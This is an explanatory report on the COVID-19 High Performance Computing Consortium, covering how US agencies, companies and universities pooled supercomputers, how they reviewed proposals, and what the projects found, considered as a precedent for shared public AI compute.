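# The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium as a precedent for pooled public AI compute

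## How the consortium was formed and governed

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium was a partnership of US federal agencies, technology companies, universities and foreign computing centres that gave researchers free use of supercomputers and commercial clouds for work on the pandemic. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and IBM set it up in about a week in March 2020. It supported more than 100 projects before it stopped taking requests in May 2022.

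The consortium matters to artificial intelligence because academic researchers lack the computing power that large companies have. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a typical academic respondent to a 2024 survey of AI researchers could use about four GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the United Nations University puts the share above 90% for 2025. As a result, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), groups without industrial-scale machines may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the most advanced systems. A shared pool of computers is one possible remedy, and the consortium is a recent American example in which public and private owners offered their machines through a single point of access.

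A supercomputer joins thousands of processors, grouped into units called nodes, to work on a single problem. This is called high-performance computing (HPC). Many supercomputers include graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and suit both molecular simulation and AI. A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services or Google Cloud, rents out computers in its own data centres over the internet. An allocation is a grant of time on a shared machine to a named research project.

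The usual measure of a supercomputer's speed is the petaflop, a million billion arithmetic operations a second. Manish Parashar, who headed the NSF's computing office, told Gibson in *Why are supercomputers so important for COVID-19 research?* that the NSF was contributing about 84 petaflops. He said a person doing one calculation a second would need some 2.7 billion years to do what that capacity could do in one second.

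### From first talks to launch

The fullest history is *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022). The eight people who wrote it also made up the committee that ran the consortium from day to day, so it is an organisers' account, though they acknowledge several shortcomings.

Several eventual members were already giving away computing before anyone proposed a consortium. The NSF opened its machines to COVID-19 research in a letter of 5 March 2020. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute was offering time on its AiMOS supercomputer. Google was giving $20 million in cloud credits through the Harvard Global Health Institute, Amazon had started a diagnostics programme, and Microsoft had several health projects under way. The Department of Energy was setting up a National Virtual Biotechnology Laboratory to open its own facilities, including its supercomputers.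 These efforts ran separately, so researchers had to know which owner to ask.

IBM and others in the field began discussing a joint effort on 11 and 12 March. Dario Gil, the director of IBM Research, wanted to bring together the owners of large machines. Over the weekend of 14–15 March, his colleague Michael Rosenfield took the idea to the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which then ran the two fastest supercomputers in the world. Staff at Oak Ridge, Lawrence Livermore and Argonne supported it, as did the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Rensselaer.

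On 17 March Gil approached Michael Kratsios, the US Chief Technology Officer at OSTP. Kratsios put Jake Taylor, who led OSTP's work on quantum information science, in charge of organising the government's side. Kratsios also shared the plan with Paul Dabbar, the Department of Energy's Under Secretary for Science. Taylor contacted Parashar, who suggested taking proposals through XSEDE, the NSF project that already handled requests for time on academic supercomputers.

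In the Belfer Center's *Research Communities* that October, Taylor recalled receiving the assignment on a Wednesday night, which would be 18 March, with a Monday deadline for the launch. On Thursday he negotiated with the Department of Energy, the NSF and NASA over the use of federal machines, while the organisers sought companies' agreement. By Sunday 22 March the XSEDE team had a working proposal system, and that evening President Trump announced the consortium at a press briefing. The website went live on 23 March. The first proposal arrived the next day and the first project started on 26 March.

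Taylor attributed this speed to trust built through earlier work. He had spent three years helping to set up the Quantum Economic Development Consortium, a comparable body for the quantum industry, and OSTP had recently worked with the main public and private computing organisations to update the National Strategic Computing Initiative, a federal programme from 2015. The people he needed therefore already knew one another. Dabbar similarly said in Science Node's *A problem for humankind* that IBM built supercomputers for the department's laboratories and that the two dealt with each other daily. Taylor's second condition was that everyone's interests were aligned. They plainly were in March 2020, and it is impossible to tell from a single launch how much trust would have achieved without the emergency.

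### What the members pooled

The White House launch statement listed 14 contributors: IBM, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, MIT, Rensselaer, five Department of Energy laboratories, the NSF and NASA. *IBM Helps Bring Supercomputers Into the Global Fight Against COVID-19* (Gil, 2020) put their combined offer at 16 systems with more than 330 petaflops and 34,000 GPUs. The chipmakers AMD and NVIDIA and a federally funded centre for atmospheric research joined within about two weeks, according to Nextgov's *White House Expands Coronavirus-Focused Supercomputing Consortium* (2020).

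Britain became the first country outside the United States to join, on 28 May 2020, according to the UK government's *International supercomputer pact set to fire up UK COVID-19 research*. Later member lists also include Swiss, Swedish, Korean and Japanese centres. In *Running with the Speed of Science in the Race Against COVID-19*, Dabbar (2020) estimated in June that the pool would cost more than $1 billion at commercial prices. By March 2021 the consortium was serving scientists in 17 countries (Thomas, 2021, *COVID-19 HPC Consortium reflects on past year*). Nine affiliates, most of them software firms, provided tools and technical help.

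Counts of members and projects differ between sources, partly because they date from different months. The last row below comes from the final version of the consortium's website, *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, and the November 2020 row comes from Nextgov's *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium Shifts Focus to Patient Outcomes*.

| Date | Members | Petaflops | Projects | Source |
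|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2020 | not given | over 330 | not given | Gil |
| 7 April 2020 | not given | over 400 | 15 matched | Nextgov |
| 28 May 2020 | 40 | not given | 59 supported | UK government |
| 23 June 2020 | over 40 | 483 | 63 under way | Dabbar |
| November 2020 | 43 | 600 | 91 active | Nextgov |
| November 2021 | 43 | over 600 | over 115 supported | Brase and colleagues |
| From May 2022 | 42 | 603 | 114 | COVID-19 HPC Consortium |

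The count of 43 members overstates the number of separate donors. The membership chart in Brase and colleagues' paper shows 43 only if each of the eight projects and centres listed under the NSF counts as a member. Some of these belong to universities that the chart also lists separately. The Texas Advanced Computing Center, for example, is part of the University of Texas at Austin.

Most of the speed came from a few machines. Summit, at Oak Ridge, ran at 200 petaflops, about three-fifths of the launch total if that total counted the whole machine. The largest later addition was a share of Fugaku, Japan's new flagship supercomputer, worth about 89 petaflops. Together the two made up nearly half of the final total of 603 petaflops. NASA's machines supplied about 19 petaflops. The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency offered ten supercomputers totaling roughly 32 petaflops, 23 of them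 from Lassen. The website described the kinds of computer researchers could use on the IBM, Google and Microsoft clouds, but not how many were available.

All these totals measure how fast the machines could run, not how much work they did for COVID-19 researchers. The owners also had other users to serve. At launch, Route Fifty's *HPC resources for COVID-19 research* (2020) described access to "portions of 16 supercomputing systems". The website was inconsistent, listing Fugaku by the share set aside for the pandemic but Summit by its full speed.

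Machine hours are a better measure of use, though few figures exist. In April 2020 an NVIDIA executive told Nextgov that eight COVID-19 projects had used nearly 1.5 million GPU-hours on Summit. Summit had 4,608 nodes with six GPUs each, so this equals running the entire machine for about 54 hours. The consortium never linked its members' systems to a common accounting system, so no total for its whole life can be calculated.

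The petaflop figures also cannot be compared with those that AI companies quote for their own machines. Scientific computing normally counts operations on 64-bit numbers, while AI training can use shorter, less precise numbers, which the same hardware processes faster. The consortium's website listed Fugaku's peak as 537 petaflops at 64 bits and 2,150 at 16 bits, the precision it associated with AI training.

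### The agreement and the committees

Each member accepted a short statement of intent rather than a contract, and no money changed hands. As Brase and colleagues summarise the terms, members would provide computing and expertise at no cost to COVID-19 researchers. They would take part at their own risk, without liability to each other and without any intent to influence or restrict one another.

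Taylor kept the legal agreements as light as possible so that the consortium could start "in days, rather than years". *The Public-Purpose Consortium* (Taylor, 2020) includes "Keep It Lightweight" among its recommended principles for partnerships of this kind. But because the consortium had no formal agreements and used a mixture of public and private machines, it could support only open, publishable research. Brase and colleagues thought that this restriction probably reduced its value to companies working on treatments.

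An Executive Board had the final say. It met weekly at first and monthly later, reviewed progress, approved new members and set the general direction. Gil and Dabbar co-chaired the board in June 2020. By November 2021 Gil was sole chair, and Barbara Helland, who ran the Department of Energy's programme for advanced scientific computing, was executive director. The other board members came from Amazon Web Services, Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Microsoft, NASA, the NSF, Rensselaer and the University of Texas.

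The Science and Computing Executive Committee, which sat below the board, handled daily operations. It oversaw proposal reviews, tracked projects' progress and publicised results. Helland and Rosenfield led the committee. Its other members were Parashar; Thuc Hoang of the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency; James Brase of Lawrence Livermore; John Towns of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, who also directed XSEDE; and James Sexton and Nancy Campbell of IBM.

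Three smaller groups reported to this committee:

- The Scientific Review Sub-Committee drew specialists from many research organisations. They judged the merit of proposals and recommended the good ones.
- The Computing Matching Sub-Committee consisted of representatives of the members that supplied computers. It assigned each recommended project to the machine the researchers had asked for or to another that suited. Brase and Towns led both this group and the review group.
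- The membership committee, under Rosenfield, considered organisations that wanted to join. Applicants had to describe what they would give free of charge and name the experts who would help researchers use it. OSTP vetted them, the executive committee made a recommendation and the board decided.

So every board seat in November 2021 belonged to an organisation that contributed to the pool, and the machines' owners made up the group that matched projects to machines. Neither the board nor the executive committee included anyone from a health agency. At the launch, President Trump had said that the contributors would work with the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research (White House, 2020). Brase and colleagues later wrote that early collaboration with that agency and other health and emergency bodies could have significantly increased the consortium's effect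 on patient care and epidemiology.

Owners also kept control of their own machines. In the Department of Energy's *Q&A with Under Secretary Paul Dabbar* (2020), Dabbar said that one member would take responsibility for each selected project and discuss any terms of access with the researchers. The researchers then signed the host's usual agreements and went through its usual checks. The consortium pointed out promising projects to the owners but did not direct how they used their computers, an arrangement Taylor compared to a fast track into each partner's existing process.

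Joining was easy because a company or laboratory gave up no authority by taking part. But the arrangement also left the consortium with no computers of its own and no contractual right to any. It created few conflicts between participants' interests when the research was on a virus. AI research is a harder case because some of the same companies build the systems that outside researchers may want to examine. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* asks whether those researchers can test companies' claims without depending on the companies for the means to do it.

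### The change of focus and the closure

In November 2020 the consortium announced a second phase, which gave priority to projects likely to help patients within six months. It particularly wanted models of patient response to the virus built from large clinical datasets, checks on models of vaccine response, studies of combinations of existing drugs, and epidemiological models that used several kinds of data. It still welcomed other proposals. Jamie Thomas, a general manager at IBM, told Nextgov that much more anonymised patient data had become available since the spring.

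The six-month limit was not new. According to Taylor, the founders had asked from the beginning for proposals that could make a difference within that time. But the subject matter had shifted towards patient care, where the consortium had been weakest. Looking back in 2022, Brase and colleagues judged that projects close to patient care had been less successful than the rest. They cited restrictions on patient data, weak links with front-line medicine and medical groups' lack of experience with supercomputers. By then the organisers were also publicising finished work and arguing for a permanent reserve of computing for national emergencies.

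The consortium stopped accepting requests on 1 May 2022. Projects with an active allocation could use it until its stated end date. On its website, the consortium advised anyone who needed more computing to approach a provider directly or apply to an existing allocation programme.

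## How proposals were reviewed and matched to machines

Researchers applied for any of the consortium's machines through one online form. Each proposal then went through scientific review, matching to a machine or cloud provider, and onboarding (the host site's own checks, agreements and account set-up).

The process could be very quick. Thomas Cheatham's team at the University of Utah wanted to design peptides (short chains of amino acids) that would block an enzyme to help curb COVID-19. Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* reports that the team applied on the last Sunday of March 2020 and had approval by that Tuesday. The team then used Blue Waters in Illinois and two machines in Texas, Longhorn and Frontera. Cheatham, who had held large NSF allocations before, said that both the immediate access and the size of the award had helped.

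### From application to first run

At launch, the consortium limited proposals to two pages, according to MICDE's *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, a notice to University of Michigan researchers. It later raised the limit to three. Applicants had to leave out proprietary information because staff from several computing sites would read the proposals. Some organisers hoped for results well within the six-month limit. In the launch week, Christopher Hill, an MIT scientist on the steering committee, spoke of advances within one week to three months, though he expected vaccine projects to take longer, according to Hall and Chu's *MIT joins White House supercomputing effort to speed up search for COVID-19* (2020).

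Teams submitted their proposals through XRAS, the software that XSEDE used to handle requests. Brase and colleagues list the five published criteria for review:

- the potential benefit to the COVID-19 response
- the feasibility of the technical approach
- the need for high-performance computing
- the team's knowledge and experience of high-performance computing
- the estimated amount of computing required

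Dabbar said in insideHPC's *Under Secretary Paul Dabbar on the COVID-19 HPC Consortium* (2020) that reviewers would favour projects likely to produce rapid results. The criterion on experience also favoured groups that already used supercomputers, and few medical groups did. Slides from the consortium's *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium Webinar* (2020) show 50 approved projects as of 8 May, of which universities led 32 and medical organisations two. The slides do not give the same breakdown for declined proposals, so the low number for medical organisations may reflect fewer applications.

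According to the same slides, the reviewers met three times a week. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC), which hosted some of the projects, described a faster schedule in which reviewers met daily at 11 a.m., the matching group assigned successful projects to machines that afternoon, and computing could begin as early as the next morning.

Matching took technical judgement because the machines were good at different kinds of work. Bronson Messer, science director of Oak Ridge's computing facility, told the data-centre magazine DCD that Summit suited projects that could make good use of GPUs and spread one calculation over many nodes. Hill thought that MIT's two systems, with their large memories, would be good for processing electron microscope images. Pittsburgh's Anton 2 only simulated biological molecules.

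Onboarding was the only stage where anyone signed an agreement. The organisers expected it to be slow, but Brase and colleagues report that it typically took a day or two. The host sites gave these projects priority, and a member of the matching group from the host site worked with each team. Researchers could still need help after onboarding. Jeremy Smith of Oak Ridge told DCD that it was hard to keep all of Summit's processors busy at once, so the laboratory had a group of specialists who tuned code for the machine.

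### What XSEDE supplied

The organisers could open within a week because most of this system already existed. The XSEDE team had only three days to prepare, but XRAS had been running since 2014 and handled nearly 2,000 requests a year. The team had to write new guidance and describe the new machines, but it already had the software and knew how to run a review. When the Department of Energy presented the consortium's lessons to the NSF's governing board in February 2022, its slides included the advice "Don't reinvent process".

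The consortium kept XSEDE's tools but dropped much of its timetable and paperwork. Under XSEDE's pre-pandemic reviewer manual (XSEDE 2019), researchers could submit large requests in four windows a year. Two to four reviewers read each request, and a committee of about 40 volunteers met every quarter to decide the awards. They considered whether the methods were appropriate, the research plan was sound and the project would use the machine efficiently. Applicants had to supply performance data from test runs and explain why the other computers available to them were unsuitable. Reviewers could reject a request that omitted either.

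XSEDE's reviewers also had less science to assess, because they did not reassess the merit of research that a national agency or foundation had already reviewed and funded. Few projects on a new virus can have had such a grant in March 2020, so the consortium's reviewers had to assess the science and its likely benefit themselves, from a few pages and within days.

The consortium also changed who could apply and who decided. XSEDE required the lead researcher to work at a US institution, whereas about a quarter of the consortium's proposals had come from abroad by July 2020, according to Nextgov. Under XSEDE's rules, the organisations that ran the machines could attend the committee's meetings but had no say in its recommendations. The consortium drew reviewers from its own members, some of which were also applicants. NASA, for example, contributed computers and had an approved project on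 the genetics of severe COVID-19.

### Speed and acceptance

The first proposal arrived on 24 March 2020, and the first project followed two days later. Researchers had submitted 50 proposals by 15 April and 100 by 9 May. By 15 May, less than eight weeks after the launch, 50 projects were active.

Dabbar told DCD that the reviewers generally took about three days, compared with about three months for an ordinary grant. The three-month figure is consistent with XSEDE's calendar, under which a large request submitted on 24 March would have gone to a committee meeting in June and the allocation would have begun on 1 July. But much of that wait came from the quarterly schedule rather than the reviewing itself. A permanent programme could remove some of it by accepting requests continuously, if it could find reviewers willing to meet every week.

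By 1 July 2020 the consortium had received about three-quarters of the proposals it would review by early 2022. The table shows how many it accepted.

| Date | Proposals | Outcome | Rough acceptance rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2020 | 95 received | 50 approved, 26 declined, 19 pending or on hold | 66% of those decided | COVID-19 HPC Consortium |
| 1 July 2020 | over 148 received | 78 approved, 68 of them running | 53% of those received | Nextgov |
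| Early 2022 | over 200 reviewed | over 115 supported | 57% of those reviewed | Brase and colleagues |

The final figure is approximate because both totals are minimums. It also compares proposals reviewed with projects supported, and some approved projects may never have started. None of the totals separates out resubmitted or withdrawn proposals. Part of the apparent drop between May and July comes from counting undecided proposals as rejected in the July figure. The safest conclusion is that the consortium accepted somewhat more than half of proposals. This does not show whether it chose well, because a high rate could result from either lenient reviewers or strong applicants.

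### The European fast track

The nearest comparison is the emergency call run by PRACE, the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe, an association of 26 countries that allocates time on the continent's largest supercomputers. López, Del Debbio and colleagues (2021), who ran the scheme themselves, describe how it worked in *Lessons learned from urgent computing in Europe*. Dan Stanzione, the guest editor who handled their paper, sat on the consortium's board.

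PRACE had long planned a fast track for crises but had no working mechanism when the pandemic arrived. A small committee, drawing on PRACE's existing scientific and access committees, began work on 21 March 2020, and the first requests came within days. Reviewers finished in a few days, and the computing centres then took about a week on average to allocate time. Applicants to PRACE's ordinary calls waited five months for a response. The week-old consortium reached a similar speed to PRACE's fast track, and it too adapted an existing review system.

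The fast track received 80 applications in four months, compared with 57 and 59 in two recent ordinary calls, and accepted fewer than half. It awarded half a billion core hours (one core hour is one processor core working for an hour) for use over six months. An ordinary call awards 2.5 billion over a year, so the fast track provided about 40% as much computing time per month.

PRACE was also stricter about duplication, and its committee decided not to fund several projects that pursued the same idea. It supported only six of the 17 proposals it received for virtual screening, in which a computer ranks large numbers of molecules to choose which to test in the laboratory. Because such calculations usually produce many false hits, the committee required applicants to arrange experimental tests. The consortium's five criteria did not mention overlap or laboratory testing. By 8 May it had approved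 14 projects to design small-molecule drugs, and 21 of its 50 approved projects of all kinds had plans to carry their results into experiments, clinics or policy. The categories do not match exactly, but PRACE appears to have chosen more deliberately how much of this work to support.

López and colleagues acknowledge that refusing overlapping proposals could favour the first team to apply over the best prepared one. They also had to filter out what they call opportunistic science, meaning projects attracted mainly by easy access to large machines. They redirected some of these projects to PRACE's ordinary calls.

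Both schemes had the same difficulty with research close to public health. López and colleagues found that epidemiology and studies of measures such as lockdowns could have produced useful results quickly, but researchers in those fields were less ready to use supercomputers. PRACE relaxed its technical requirements for them and sent some projects to smaller national centres. Because the two schemes were organised differently, the main cause was probably the fields' inexperience with large machines rather than the consortium's rules. López and colleagues concluded that preparation has to take place in normal times.

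### Faults and their causes

Brase and colleagues recorded several operational faults. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, added others in *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), its blueprint for a permanent emergency reserve. Some of the faults arose because the organisers had only a week to prepare, but others would probably affect any pool of volunteered machines.

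The consortium began without shared accounting because the organisers had no time to connect the members' machines to XSEDE's existing system for managing accounts and recording use. Brase and colleagues believe that doing so would have made matching and onboarding much easier and shown how much computing each project used. Lack of time is a weaker explanation for why shared accounting was still missing over the next two years. The published summary of the members' agreement includes no duty to report what they gave.

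Individual sites kept records, but these do not separate out the consortium's share. PSC counted 12 COVID-19 projects, 45 users and 18 million processor hours across the consortium, XSEDE's normal process and its own discretionary awards. Messer's figure of "hundreds of thousands of node hours" on Summit includes work from February 2020, before the consortium existed.

Haste also explains why the organisers had no authorisations in place for outside researchers to use federal supercomputers and had to arrange them during the launch. Agencies could have prepared these years earlier without changing the voluntary character of the scheme. The National Science and Technology Council thought that the consortium should also have coordinated its priorities and reviews with health agencies earlier. A voluntary partnership could have done this, but the founders had recruited organisations that owned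 computers, and health agencies were not an obvious part of that group.

Because the consortium was voluntary, its members had no agreed way to protect a company's data or divide rights to an invention, so it accepted only open, publishable work. XSEDE's rules also excluded proprietary research, so the system the consortium borrowed from it had never needed to handle such work. Companies led only five of the 50 projects approved by 8 May. The council wanted a simple framework for intellectual property, and pointed out that a pool limited to fundamental research could not support much of the work needed in other emergencies, such as cybersecurity or the protection of critical infrastructure.

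The heavy workload came from both the urgent launch and the reliance on volunteers. In the summer of 2020, DCD found that many of the researchers it interviewed were tired, that none were paid for taking part, and that many were also keeping up their usual laboratory and national security work. An urgent launch would strain any organisation, but relying on volunteers for the following two years was a choice. Brase and colleagues recommended a standing staff to handle proposals and coordinate with the computing sites, as did the council.

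Delays to other science were the most direct result of the design, since most of the computing had to come from systems that already had users. The council reported that the diversion had put other science and engineering projects on hold and might harm long-term competitiveness, though it gave no figures. Dabbar told Nextgov that operating costs such as electricity and cooling were minor compared with the cost of building the machines. That comparison leaves out the research the machines would otherwise have done. NASA probably displaced less work than other members, because it already reserved part of its capacity for national priorities and gave all of that reserve to COVID-19 researchers.

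### Who has assessed the consortium

No independent evaluation of the consortium appears to exist. Brase and colleagues ran it, and the council's blueprint is not independent of their account, because Parashar and Helland were among the blueprint's eight writers and several of its lessons repeat the organisers' wording almost exactly. Of the seven responses the council received when it asked the public for comments on a reserve, one came from the consortium's executive committee and three came from members (Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lawrence Livermore and Rensselaer).

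Outside commentary on the consortium is brief. *Pandemic Informatics*, a 2020 paper for the Computing Community Consortium (a US group of computing researchers), credited the COVID-19 consortium with showing the value of advanced computing. It also called the consortium an ad hoc effort that took significant work to set up and run, and warned that any delay can be critical in a pandemic.

Britain examined its pandemic research more thoroughly. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, had the consultancy Technopolis review its funding process in 2021 and then study the results of the funding. *Impact evaluation of UKRI's R&I funding response to COVID-19* (2023) combined a survey and interviews with lead researchers, an analysis of publications, case studies, a comparison with six other funders and an assessment of value for money.

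According to FedScoop's *Supercomputing consortium ponders how to size up and publicize coronavirus projects*, the board discussed how to measure results in April 2020, when it had 15 projects, and planned weekly reviews of researchers' accomplishments. By July, Gil was calling fast review, matching and onboarding the consortium's first major success. Most of the surviving figures concern that speed. The organisers' published accounts don't include the reviewers' assessments or any record of what happened to declined proposals, and an evaluator would need both to judge the quality of selection.

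## What the research projects found

In February 2020, two researchers in Tennessee used the Summit supercomputer to search existing drugs and natural compounds for any that might stop the new coronavirus from entering human cells. They ranked more than 8,000 compounds and picked 77 for laboratory study.

The consortium cannot take credit for this work. The second version of the researchers' preprint, *Repurposing Therapeutics for COVID-19* (2020), is dated 24 February, a month before the consortium's first project began. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Early research on existing drug compounds via supercomputing could combat coronavirus* (2020), Micholas Smith and Jeremy Smith got time on Summit through a Director's Discretionary allocation, which the laboratory could award without the consortium. Later writing made it easy to confuse their work with the consortium's. For example,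 *Using Bayesian Optimization to Accelerate Virtual Screening for the Discovery of Therapeutics* (2020) credits the consortium with enabling large-scale screening, then tests its own method on the Smiths' data.

### Computer predictions

The Smiths used docking, in which a program tries a small molecule in many positions and shapes at a site on a protein, then scores the arrangement with the lowest estimated energy. A virtual screen repeats this for a library of molecules. Because proteins flex, they first simulated the movements of the virus's spike protein and then docked the compounds into six of the resulting shapes. This took 51,575 docking runs on 8,669 molecules, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *ORNL researchers use Stampede2 to refine COVID-19 drug discovery pipeline*. Jeremy Smith said Summit needed a day or two for work that would have taken months on a normal computer.

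A high score means only that a molecule might stick to the protein. Researchers must then run an assay, a laboratory test of whether the compound does something useful, such as blocking a viral enzyme. A compound that passes may still fail against live virus in cells, break down in the body, prove toxic or have no effect on patients. Jeremy Smith said at the time that the 77 compounds were not a cure or treatment.

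The rankings were also unstable. *Supercomputer-Based Ensemble Docking Drug Discovery Pipeline with Application to Covid-19* (Acharya, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) describes the larger project that Jeremy Smith's group later ran as part of the consortium. The group simulated 24 versions of eight viral proteins and docked about 9,000 compounds into ten shapes of each. When they made the simulations seven and a half times as long, only about 55% of the top 500 compounds remained in the top 500.

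The same team showed that Summit, running software written for GPUs, could dock a billion molecules in under 24 hours. They estimated that a university cluster running an older program would need several years. But they had not finished analysing the results when they published. Even 1% of such a library is ten million compounds, far more than a laboratory can test.

Machine learning offered a way to search large libraries with less docking. Clyde, Brettin and colleagues (2021), in *Protein-Ligand Docking Surrogate Models*, a paper led from Argonne National Laboratory, thank the consortium for computing time. They docked about six million purchasable molecules against sites on the virus's proteins. For each of 31 sites, they then trained a neural network on up to a million of the results, giving extra weight to the rare molecules with good scores. Each network learned to predict a docking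 score from a molecule's chemical properties, without searching for the best fit. Because it learned from docking scores, it could not correct the docking program's mistakes about which molecules really bind.

One Summit node could score about 258,000 molecules a second with the network, compared with 1.37 by docking. That is about 190,000 times faster, though the paper's abstract gives the speedup as six orders of magnitude, or a million times. The team ran the networks on 3.8 billion compounds.

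For the final ranking, they proposed using the network as a filter and docking only the most promising molecules. If *s* is the share of molecules that go on to docking, *D* is the docking speed and *M* is the network's speed, then:

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + *D*/*M*)

Because *D*/*M* is only about 0.000005, the speed-up depends almost entirely on *s*. Estimates from Clyde and colleagues show that docking fewer molecules saves time but misses more of the molecules that full docking would have ranked highest.

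| Share of library docked | Speed-up | Top-ranked molecules kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | nearly all |
| 1% | 100 times | about 70% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | about 20% |

Faster computers would barely change these figures, but a more accurate network would, because researchers could then safely discard more of the library. The group seems to have made progress on this. In the title of a later paper, they claim a 100-fold speed-up "with no significant change in detection". *Navigating the Pharma 4.0 revolution*, a systematic review of AI in drug development, lists that later paper among its studies.

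Jennifer Diaz and her colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York looked for pairs of existing drugs that might work better together than separately. They used a method based on gene activity to make 35 billion predictions on Summit, then narrowed these to about ten pairs that they expected to act on the human and viral proteins involved in COVID-19. Brase and colleagues reported in 2022 that laboratory tests were under way but gave no results, so this report classes the project's findings as predictions.

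### Laboratory tests

Acharya and colleagues checked some of their predictions against experiments that the US National Institutes of Health had run separately on 2,900 chemicals. In a test of whether compounds stopped the spike protein from attaching to its human receptor, 6.1% of the chemicals were strongly active. Among the 235 that appeared in the team's top-500 lists for the spike, the rate was 14%. The institutes had tested only four of the 17 compounds in the top-10 lists, and all four were strongly active.

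The results were weaker for the main protease, an enzyme the virus needs to multiply. About 5.7% of all the chemicals were at least moderately active, compared with 7% to 14% of those that docking ranked highly, and the 14% was one compound out of seven. So docking did better than picking compounds at random, especially at the very top of the rankings. These tests used isolated proteins and did not measure whether a compound stopped infection.

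According to Brase and colleagues, Jeremy Smith's project, which ran on Summit and Google's cloud, found several new inhibitors of viral proteins and three approved drugs that reduced the live virus's ability to infect cells. Two of the compounds it identified were in clinical trials by early 2022.

Acharya and colleagues had earlier named three compounds from the original February screen that were in trials: hypericin (found in St John's wort), the cancer drug imatinib and the plant compound quercetin. None of them has become a standard treatment for COVID-19. A compound's entry into a trial in 2020 was also weak evidence that the prediction about it was right. Acharya and colleagues complained in the same paper that many trials were testing drugs with no known target in the virus, including an influenza drug whose usual target the coronavirus lacks.

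The Argonne group's clearest laboratory result came from conventional docking rather than machine learning. In *High-Throughput Virtual Screening and Validation*, Clyde, Galanie and colleagues (2021) docked 6.5 million commercially available molecules into five structures of the main protease and chose 116. Some were unavailable and others had features that often cause false positives, so they tested 72 in the laboratory. Seven of these reduced the enzyme's activity by at least a quarter.

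The best compound, MCULE-5948770040, halved the enzyme's activity at a concentration of 4.2 micromolar (a lower figure means a stronger compound). X-ray images showed that it sat in the enzyme much as the computer had predicted. The team used machine learning afterwards to analyse how the molecule affected the enzyme's movements. They had not yet tested it against live virus, and acknowledged that other groups already had stronger inhibitors.

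*Recent Advances in SARS-CoV-2 Main Protease Inhibitors*, a review, reports that another group, Gao and colleagues, used the molecule as the starting point for GC-14, which was about ten times as strong against the enzyme and also worked against the virus in cells. The original screen had therefore produced a useful lead, but chemists had to redesign the molecule before anyone showed an antiviral effect.

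### The COVID Moonshot

The COVID Moonshot was an open project to design an antiviral drug against the coronavirus's main protease. It invited scientists anywhere to propose molecules, then made and tested the promising ones. PostEra, an AI drug-discovery company that helped run it, used Amazon's cloud through the consortium. Brase and colleagues reported more than 300 assay results on the crowdsourced designs and said 20 compounds showed potency against the protease.

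Chemists then spent years improving the compounds. Boby, Fearon and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023 as *Open Science Discovery of Potent Non-Covalent SARS-CoV-2 Main Protease Inhibitors*. According to the Pharma 4.0 review, their inhibitor's strength was 37 nanomolar (0.037 micromolar) against the enzyme and 64 nanomolar against the virus in cells. Against the enzyme, it was roughly 100 times as strong as the Argonne group's original molecule, although different laboratories' assays are not exactly comparable.

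The leading compounds were potent, but they had problems with how the body broke them down and might damage DNA. *Open-science discovery of DNDI-6510, a compound that addresses genotoxic and metabolic liabilities* describes efforts to fix these problems. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a non-profit developer, says that the Moonshot selected DNDI-6510 as its best candidate in the second half of 2022. The project's leaders later told Fierce Biotech, in *'The power of open innovation for drug discovery'*, that they expected to be ready for a first human trial in 2025. DNDi reports that the compound instead failed in early testing.

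A backup compound, ASAP-0017445, has replaced it. In September 2025, DNDi announced that the backup had become a pre-clinical candidate, a compound chosen for the formal safety work that comes before human trials. It is active against several coronaviruses, including the one that causes MERS, and DNDi calls it the first coronavirus antiviral "with its origins in artificial intelligence". DNDi says the compound has come through a first phase of toxicology studies but still needs further ones, along with a suitable formulation and manufacture to medical standards. Much of its development took place in a successor programme funded by the National Institutes of Health, long after PostEra's work with the consortium.

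Two other drugs that block the main protease reached patients much sooner. According to *Identification of SARS-CoV-2 Mpro inhibitors through deep reinforcement learning*, Paxlovid won approval in 2021 and ensitrelvir in 2022. The Moonshot may have helped with ensitrelvir. One of its leaders told Fierce Biotech that Shionogi, the Japanese company behind the drug, had referred to early Moonshot data while developing it. That would be a benefit of publishing results openly, but it falls far short of showing that the consortium's computing contributed to an approved drug.

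### Clinical and public-health uses

Some projects outside drug discovery could be put to use sooner. During the early ventilator shortage, Amanda Randles's team at Duke University modelled the air flow when two or more patients share one machine. Patients' lungs differ in how strongly they resist air, so a simple split could give one patient too much and another too little. The team ran its simulations on Microsoft's cloud. Brase and colleagues say that this allocation enabled the team to ask the Food and Drug Administration for emergency authorisation of a splitting device. They do not say whether the agency granted the request.

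John Davis of the University of California San Diego built a model of how the virus spread between California counties. It forecast deaths by age group and the need for hospital and intensive-care beds in each county. The state's public health department published the forecasts on its website alongside other COVID-19 models. This made the work available to officials during the pandemic, but nobody appears to have measured whether it improved their decisions.

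Other teams studied how virus-laden droplets moved through classrooms, how mutations might affect tests and vaccines, and whether the gene-editing system CRISPR could provide faster tests. The classroom study was clearly relevant to reopening schools, but Brase and colleagues do not name a school or authority that used it.

### The totals and the medical verdict

By the end of 2021, the consortium's projects had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other products, including papers featured on the covers of two scientific journals. That is fewer than one for each of the 115 or more projects. Output was also uneven, with Guowei Wei's group at Michigan State University, which studied mutations, accounting for ten accepted papers. The total leaves out later work, such as the Moonshot's 2023 paper, and is a poor measure of how useful each item was.

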